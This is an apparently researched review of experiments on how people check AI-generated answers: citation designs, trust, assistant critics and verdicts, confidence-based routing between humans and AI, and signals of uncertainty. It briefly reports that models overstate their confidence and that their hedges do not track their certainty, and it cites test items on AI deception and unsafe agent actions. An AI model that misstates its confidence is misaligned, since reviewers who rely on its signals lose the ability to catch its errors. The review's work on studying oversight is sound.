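| Links to table cells (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | Plain text beside the same table | 21% shorter | No difference found |
| Passage citations (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Whole-document citations | 41–53% shorter | Not measured |
| Highlighted web pages (Zhang and colleagues) | List of source links | About 43 seconds shorter | Similar overall accuracy |
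| Retrieved passages (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | 28% shorter per correct verdict | No clear difference |
| Highlighted reasoning (*HoT*) | Reasoning without highlights | 24% shorter | Fewer |
| Highlights that include opposing evidence (*eTracer*) | Display without opposing evidence | Slightly longer | More |
| Links to web pages (Kim and colleagues) | Same answer without links | Longer | More |

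In these studies, the designs that helped people catch more errors also made them slower. The faster designs helped people find evidence sooner, but people didn't use the time saved to examine it more closely. Saving that time could still benefit an organisation that already checks every claim thoroughly, but there is less reason to expect more precise links alone to help if reviewers miss errors because they accept answers too readily.

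The designs can't be ranked by these percentages because the comparison conditions differ. Passage citations may save more time when compared with whole-document citations than when compared with plain text and a short source. The tasks also ranged from judging a single factual answer to checking a summary against a table with hundreds of entries.

### Trust without checking

Citations can raise trust in an answer even when few people check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive answers with no citations, one citation or five. Hovering over a citation number displayed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a web search for the answer, while others got random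 addresses from searches for earlier participants' questions.

Mean trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. More citations made people more likely to check. Of those who got five per answer, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 who got one.

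People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they had checked. The study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt led them to check. Those who hovered over a random citation didn't trust later answers significantly less.

The data from Ding and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and random addresses subtracted 0.27, so random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations. With this number of ratings, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had checked.

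Random and relevant citations look identical until someone hovers over them, and so few people hovered that the link addresses could hardly have caused most of the 0.27-point gap. Chance differences between the groups are a more likely cause. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of both this gap and the benefit of citations over no citations.

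*Just Checking* (2025), a blog article about trust in generative AI, reports that people in Li and Aral's experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* trusted answers more when they had references, even if the references were wrong or invented.

Trust and ease of checking can also move in opposite directions. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) asked 104 employees of a multinational technology company to rate eight ways of annotating one answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. For instance, they called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary, although the Wikipedia paragraph displayed below the answer described the film as a comedy.

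Six designs used coloured highlights or numbers to show factuality scores, which estimate how well each word or phrase agrees with the source. The other two showed source attribution, using either reference numbers in the answer or highlights on the relevant parts of the source.

| Design | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | Ease of judging accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 2.63 | 4.29 |
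| Factuality scores (range across six designs) | 3.21–3.62 | 4.32–4.88 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlights on the source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

All eight designs raised trust significantly. Three of the factuality designs made accuracy feel easier to judge, but both attribution designs made it feel harder. Some participants said the annotations overwhelmed or distracted them.

The order of the designs may have affected these ratings. Everyone saw the plain version first, then the six factuality designs and finally the attribution designs, all showing the same answer. By the time participants reached the attribution designs, they had repeatedly seen colours or scores that marked the errors for them, so reference numbers may have seemed unhelpful in comparison. The factuality scores were also made by hand for the survey, and real software would sometimes mark the wrong words.

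In the studies by Ding and colleagues and by Do and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they had citation numbers or source highlights. Neither study measured checking time or detection of unsupported claims, so they don't show whether these features make checking faster or more accurate.

### Getting people to check

People tend to check when they already have doubts. Yazan (2026) found that the decision to verify a chatbot's answer depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, not on the properties of the answer. Some participants checked regardless of context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, also found that people were more likely to verify information they were sceptical about. Prompts to verify didn't increase checking, and highly credible sources reduced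 it, so a link to a respected organisation can discourage people from checking.

A friendly style may reduce doubt further. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested whether a way to verify answers could counteract this effect, as described in a Penn State news story, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants each sent one prompt to a supposed AI health assistant, which replied with false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible.

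The researchers varied what participants could do about the answer:

- Some saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong.
- Some had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, which they could ignore.
- Some had to click the button before continuing.
- Some had no verification option.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half verified when they had the option. People who chose to click may already have had doubts, which could explain some of the difference between them and those who didn't. Because the assistant gave false information, lower trust was always the right response, but people might have become equally suspicious of correct answers.

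Opening the evidence doesn't guarantee a full check either. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) observed five graduate students using a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease from a database of facts extracted from scientific papers. The chatbot showed its answer beside tables of the facts it had retrieved. The researchers had set it up to make errors, such as reversing positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases, and warned participants that answers might be wrong.

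Participants usually read the answer first and then searched the tables for entries that matched it. One accepted an answer after checking "a couple of strings of information". Another skipped the check when the answer was what they expected. Checking this way can confirm that a fact appears in the table but miss a contradictory entry or an error in the reasoning. Five people are too few to show how common this behaviour is, but it is consistent with the results for highlights that mark only supporting evidence.

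The researchers then built VArify, which withholds the answer until the user ticks a box to confirm they have reviewed a summary of the evidence. It also displays the retrieved facts as a network, with links to sentences from the original papers. Six food scientists tried it. One looked for answers in the network before ticking the box, but another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The researchers didn't measure checking time or compare error detection with the earlier interface, so the study doesn't show whether VArify improves either.

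One of the food scientists caught an error that checking the answer against the database would have missed. The database recorded that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, but the linked sentence from the paper described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into the blueberries.

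## Does help from a second AI make reviewers more accurate?

In most experiments, reviewers judge more claims correctly with help from a second AI than without it, but the gain comes mainly when that AI is right. When it is wrong, reviewers who see its verdict and reasoning often do worse than people working alone. Assistants that supply evidence but no verdict have done less harm, though in the main study of this approach the benefit disappeared once reviewers had more practice.

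### Forms of help

An AI assistant can do a small part of the check or nearly all of it. Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to check a sentence from start to finish. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. Software rejects any output whose quotations don't match the search results word for word. The researchers could then hide any part of the output from reviewers. Their paper illustrates the full display with a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

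| Form of help | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Search results | The assistant's queries, with a short extract from each page found |
| Selected evidence | Quotations such as "Adults aged 19 to 64 need 40mg of vitamin C a day" |
| Reasoning | An explanation that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, more than a day's requirement |
| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Confidence score | "High (95%)" |

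Other assistants write critiques, which list possible faults in a text and link each one to the relevant words. An assistant can also present arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy side by side.

### Complementarity

Comparing assisted with unassisted reviewers shows whether the assistant helps people, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would be more accurate alone. Human-AI complementarity means that the combination is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Complementarity matters most to an organisation that could use the AI's verdicts directly. If the law or company policy requires a human decision, it may be enough that assisted reviewers are more accurate than unassisted ones.

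*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same design was used for spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people an explanation or a confidence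 score made no significant difference on average.

For a combination to beat both, the human and the AI have to make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens on 3,957 items. The items covered factual questions, reasoning, values, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents and deception by AI models. Three people judged each item without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, the results were:

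| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A system that always picked the right answer when either the human or the AI had it would be right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of cases where only the human was right the "opportunity", because the human could correct the AI, and the 15.5% where only the AI was right the "risk", because the human could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Any system that chooses between the two answers can beat the more accurate of the two by at most the smaller of these figures, here 12.7 percentage points.

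People also added more than a second model did. On the held-out test items, always picking the correct verdict when either Sonnet or the human panels gave it would have reached 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But people add this advantage only when their errors differ from the AI's, and a reviewer who copies an assistant's verdict also copies its errors.

### Early critics and explanations

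OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, and other contractors reviewed it, taking a median of about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

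In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams caught more bugs than people working alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

Critics point out faults, which gives reviewers reasons to reject a text. Explanations can also give them reasons to accept it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, but half were true. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

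| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations instead of 2.5. But people who read a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who had no help.

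Opposing arguments reduced this harm, but they also reduced accuracy on claims that ChatGPT had explained correctly. Many participants chose whichever side sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that ranking in its argument for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against it. A reader who had only the two arguments could not look up the correct ranking.

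Showing the passages together with the explanation did not solve the problem either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages, but they were still only 43% accurate when the explanation was wrong. People who saw only the explanation were 35% accurate in those cases, but with 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence without a verdict

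Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an assistant could help reviewers by showing its evidence without its judgement. They focused on sentences where the AI had low confidence, because those are the ones it makes sense for an organisation to send to people.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers had it check each sentence 50 times and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of outputs that gave that verdict as its confidence. They then used confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using people's majority verdict otherwise.

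| Sentences | Number | AI alone | Unassisted majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% (calculated) | 82% (calculated) |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. Sending only those sentences to people, who had no AI assistance, raised the accuracy of the whole system from 87.7% to 89.3%, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

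The researchers then ran ten groups at the same time, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw opposing arguments. The table gives the average accuracy of individual reviewers on the 280 unsure sentences for five of these groups.

| What reviewers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
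|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| Opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

One figure caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives it as 67.3%. Only 67.3% is consistent with the other two numbers in that row.

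Selected evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points when the AI's verdict was right and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy much more when the AI was right, but lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

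The quotations probably remained useful when the verdict was wrong because the AI could find a relevant page and then misread it. A reviewer who saw only the quotation could still read it correctly. Selecting the quotations also mattered, as reviewers took longest with raw search results, which did not make them more accurate.

The verdict seems to have caused most of the over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, reviewers were significantly less accurate if they saw a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score, but not if they saw reasoning without a verdict. A verdict alone also lowered their accuracy in these cases, but the drop was not quite significant. Double pay for accurate work did not prevent the harm from verdicts shown with reasoning. Opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but brought no benefit, perhaps because they doubled the amount of text and reviewers ignored it.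 The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

The overall benefit of evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Its p-value is 0.023, but a standard correction for the nine comparisons with the unassisted group would require a value below about 0.006. Evidence was not significantly better than most other forms of help. The contrast between right and wrong verdicts is better supported, because the harm from verdicts with reasoning has a p-value below 0.001.

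Reviewers took longer with every form of help than they did alone, and evidence slowed them more than some other forms did. In the CSIRO experiment, reviewers were instead fastest with AI explanations, but the comparison group there had to search a full article.

### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough verdicts for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the sentences the AI was unsure about. Using the majority's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when unassisted people judged the sentences the AI was unsure about. The majority vote with evidence led to about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

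Part of the two-point gain over unassisted routing may have come from practice. The repeat was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave, when the task was new. The repeat also had no unassisted group working at the same time for comparison. In addition, the researchers had chosen the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy of any routed system.

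The third wave gives a fairer comparison because its assisted and unassisted groups worked at the same time. By then the reviewers had more practice.

| What practised reviewers saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 unsure sentences | Accuracy of the whole routed system |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | No clear difference | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No clear difference | 89.3% |
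| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but evidence added only 0.2 points. The full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, made individual reviewers significantly less accurate than having no help. Unassisted reviewers had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on these sentences, so they may have learned to find what the assistant had been pointing out.

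Another possible explanation is that weaker reviewers dropped out between waves, which would raise the average without anyone learning. People could also join more than one group in the third wave, so some unassisted reviewers may have picked up search habits from the assistant. Whatever the explanation, a trial with newcomers can't show how useful an assistant will be to staff who check AI output every day.

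### Tests on other tasks

Later studies tried to repeat the success of routing on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. Routing items between them raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those items.

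The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on items where the AI was unsure. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had alone. Failing to help on those items is a smaller problem than the harm from verdicts in the DeepMind experiment.

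Shi and colleagues did find lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes, in a larger study with 416 people and 35,613 judgements. They compared reviewing without help to reviewing with two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. The reviewer answered the rest and could change Gemini's answers.

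| | No help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Change on items that the same model got right | – | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Seeing candidate answers barely changed reviewers' overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points on the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% that it got right, for a net loss of 0.8 points across all items. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

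Offering alternatives did little to prevent these losses. On two of the eight sets of tasks, the researchers looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right. Of the reviewers who picked a listed answer, only 11% in one set and 16% in the other chose the right one, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. Splitting the task also left reviewers with less to do than the researchers intended. On one large set of factual questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

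Assistance can also create new errors. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a fixed number of years after those of a musician and a producer. Gemini's final answer was right, but reviewers saw only its answers to some of the smaller questions. The three assisted reviewers each started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong director.

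Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, because they ran each condition as a separate online study and cannot confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. Still, chance differences in ability are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Weaker reviewers in the assisted groups could explain the lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but they would probably also have done worse on the other items, where the assisted groups did better.

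The size of the losses is harder to trust. The study classified items by whether each model's separate, unassisted answer was right, but the advice a reviewer saw may have differed from that answer. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when producing their separate answers but not when helping reviewers. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one such set, and an assistant with web access might have lowered it much less.

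The study also shows that data handling can easily create or reverse an effect. On one set of tasks, an early version of the data had more than seven unassisted verdicts per question but about three assisted ones. Larger panels give more accurate majority votes, so this imbalance made unassisted review look better than it was. On another set, software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses because of their formatting but almost none from reviewers who had the smaller questions, which made the smaller questions look more helpful than they were. The researchers corrected both problems before calculating their results.

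Shi and colleagues tested routing, which sends each item to either the human or the AI, on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. The DeepMind system had an advantage because its AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

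### Verdicts or evidence alone

Showing reviewers the AI's verdicts makes them much more accurate when the AI is right, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues it cut reviewing time by more than half. Supporters of showing verdicts can expect these gains to become more frequent as models improve. The argument for showing only evidence is that reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes, and verdicts make them worse at catching them.

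How often the assistant is right largely decides which form gives better overall accuracy. Suppose that reviewers who see a verdict do G points better than reviewers who see only evidence when the assistant is right, and L points worse when it is wrong. Verdicts then give higher accuracy on average if the assistant is right more often than this:

break-even accuracy = L ÷ (G + L)

| Experiment | G | L | Break-even accuracy | Assistant's actual accuracy |
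|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, unsure sentences | 6.7 | 19 | 74% | 60.5% |
| Si and colleagues | 8 | 19 | 70% | 78% |

The two break-even points are close, although the studies used different models and claims. They also fit the overall results. Evidence did better in the DeepMind experiment, where the assistant was right less often than the break-even point, and explanations did slightly better in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where it was right more often. The calculation is rough because G and L come from small groups and may vary with the difficulty of the claims.

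Above the break-even point, the AI alone may be more accurate than reviewers given either kind of help. In the DeepMind experiments, it was right on about 92% of the sentences where its confidence was high, and people with its help did not beat it across the full set. Showing reviewers the AI's verdicts is therefore most useful when a person has to make the final decision and the AI is usually right. An organisation that can choose which sentences people review can accept the AI's confident verdicts and give reviewers evidence for the rest.

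Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of an assistant. When errors are rare, an assistant that called every claim supported would exceed both break-even points, but reviewers who followed it would miss every error. Whether an assistant helps reviewers catch errors depends on how often it recognizes unsupported claims. That rate may be especially low when the assistant is the same model that wrote the text, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates separately, so their results don't show whether wrong verdicts mostly led people to accept errors or to reject correct claims.

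One recent experiment found less harm from explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested 208 people on a fact-checking task with AI advice, varying the type of explanation, the AI's certainty and whether the AI was correct. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. However, the comparison group saw the AI's certainty as a number, so it may already have been relying on the advice too much. In the DeepMind experiment, a verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance even without reasoning.

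Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the assistant's, which Shi and colleagues suggest to keep human judgement independent. An organisation could test this in a pilot on a few hundred labelled claims, with one group of reviewers seeing evidence alone, one seeing the assistant's verdict immediately and one seeing it after recording their own. The pilot would need enough claims that the assistant gets wrong, because the three designs are most likely to differ on those.

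## Do reviewers notice and act on signs of uncertainty?

Reviewers usually trust an answer less when it includes a sign of uncertainty, but the effect is often small, and the sign doesn't reliably lead them to check the doubtful part. In one large experiment, people were more accurate when some of the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". In another, coloured marks on doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. Few studies can explain such results, because they record reviewers' final verdicts but little of what happened before them.

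### Four steps and a test for each

A sign of uncertainty can be a hedging word, such as "probably", or a mark that software adds, such as a highlight or a percentage. It helps reviewers catch an error only if they notice the sign, understand how much doubt it is meant to convey, check the claim it applies to and change their verdict.

Suppose an AI summary contains the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure within a week", and the software highlights the last three words because it is unsure of them. One reviewer may read past the highlight, and another may take it for emphasis. A third may understand it but not open the source, and a fourth may open the source and misread it. All four accept the claim, but a brighter colour would help only the first of them. Each step therefore needs its own test:

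| Step | Test | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the mark | Hide the text afterwards and ask which claims carried a mark | Share of marked claims picked, and share of unmarked claims picked by mistake |
| Reading its strength | Ask how many of 100 claims with this mark would be wrong | Reviewers' answers and the strength the designer intended |
| Checking the marked part | Log which source passages reviewers open | How often they check the same claim with and without the mark |
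| Changing the verdict | Show the mark to only half of the reviewers | How often each half flags the claim, separately for supported and unsupported claims |

The memory test alerts reviewers to the marks, so it should come at the end of the session. A useful mark makes reviewers flag more unsupported claims without flagging many more supported ones. If they flag many more of both, the mark has only made them more suspicious.

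*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes material that would suit the second test. A language model wrote 50 replies to a question about how old a musician was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to answer. People then annotated expressions of confidence like these. The underlying answer was always 20, so differences in how people rate the replies must come from the wording.

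Many studies instead report agreement with the AI, the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Agreement doesn't show whether anyone noticed a mark, understood it or checked the source. A reviewer who missed the mark may agree with the AI, and so may one who saw it, opened the source and found the AI was right. People can also agree by coincidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But* that people who never saw the AI's answers matched them on 58.4% of yes-or-no questions. Agreement can help show whether reviewers acted on a mark, but only when researchers compare conditions and separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

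### How software estimates uncertainty

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and give each possible next token a probability. A low probability means the model had other plausible options. To calculate the uncertainty of a word made of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues subtracted the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities from 1. For example, a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90% has an uncertainty of 26%.

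Word probabilities partly measure uncertainty about phrasing. A model may assign similar probabilities to "bought" and "acquired" even when the purchase itself is well established, and it may assign a very high probability to a wrong date.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or let it hedge in words. This takes little effort, but models tend to overstate their confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models often hedge, but their hedges don't reliably track their underlying certainty.

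A method that takes more computation is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Jain and colleagues used this to decide which sentences to send to people. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Even a clear, well-understood mark can reduce detection if the software puts it on the wrong claims. If M is the share of unsupported claims that the software marks, then:

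detection rate = M × detection rate for marked errors + (1 − M) × detection rate for unmarked errors

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors in plain text. When software marks passages as uncertain, they catch 70% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones, because they skim the rest of the text. If the software marks 90% of the errors, overall detection rises to 65%. If it marks 40% of them, detection falls to 40%, even though reviewers do check the marked passages more carefully. In this example, the marks help only if the software marks more than 60% of the errors.

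### How people read hedges

People disagree about what probability common hedges express. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research in which people used and interpreted "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same expression as a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. A reviewer might therefore assign a higher probability to a "possible" headache than to a "possible" rare disease.

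Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer with each of these openings:

| Opening of the answer | Share of cases in which people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

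The paper's published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. If so, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between "not sure" and "sure".

Warren and colleagues found much weaker effects in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most screenshots signalled high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or the wording of the answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. The kind of signal made no significant difference.

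That gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether the answer was correct had no larger effect, even though one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day and another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass.

Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, but the researchers didn't test whether they had noticed the confidence signal or how they understood it. Participants may have overlooked it, interpreted it in different ways, or understood it and decided to ignore it. Differing interpretations are plausible because people interviewed by Warren and colleagues gave conflicting meanings for the same percentage.

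In the same experiment, participants who learned that an answer was wrong lost more trust if the chatbot had signalled high confidence. The researchers conclude that cautious signals may be safer for people looking up information.

### The "I'm not sure, but" experiment

Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of hedges in AI answers. In September 2023, 404 people in the US each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the internet. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

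In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
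|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

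Surprisingly, even random hedges improved accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made people more careful with every answer, not just the hedged ones. Extra care helps when half of the answers are wrong, but it might help little with a more accurate AI. People who were given no AI answers were the most accurate group and the fastest.

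The evidence for first-person wording is weaker than the table suggests. A direct comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges significantly reduced agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant, but they did make people less willing to use the system again.

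The study also shows why researchers should log whether people check sources instead of asking them. Across the groups with AI answers, people said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if the link's title matched it.

People reported searching the internet more often after a first-person hedge, for 34.1% of questions instead of 23.0%, but they did not click more links. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a six-person pilot in which people opened the source for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of those without. A pilot this small can't settle whether hedges increase checking.

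Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, citing the 2024 experiment. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their own users.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI's answers had uncertainty marks on the whole answer, on each reasoning step, on each word or not at all. Four of the AI's answers were wrong, including one stating that the drug spironolactone has official US approval for treating acne.

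The word marks shaded uncertain words in red. The reasoning-step marks were a diagram that linked the AI's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
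| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

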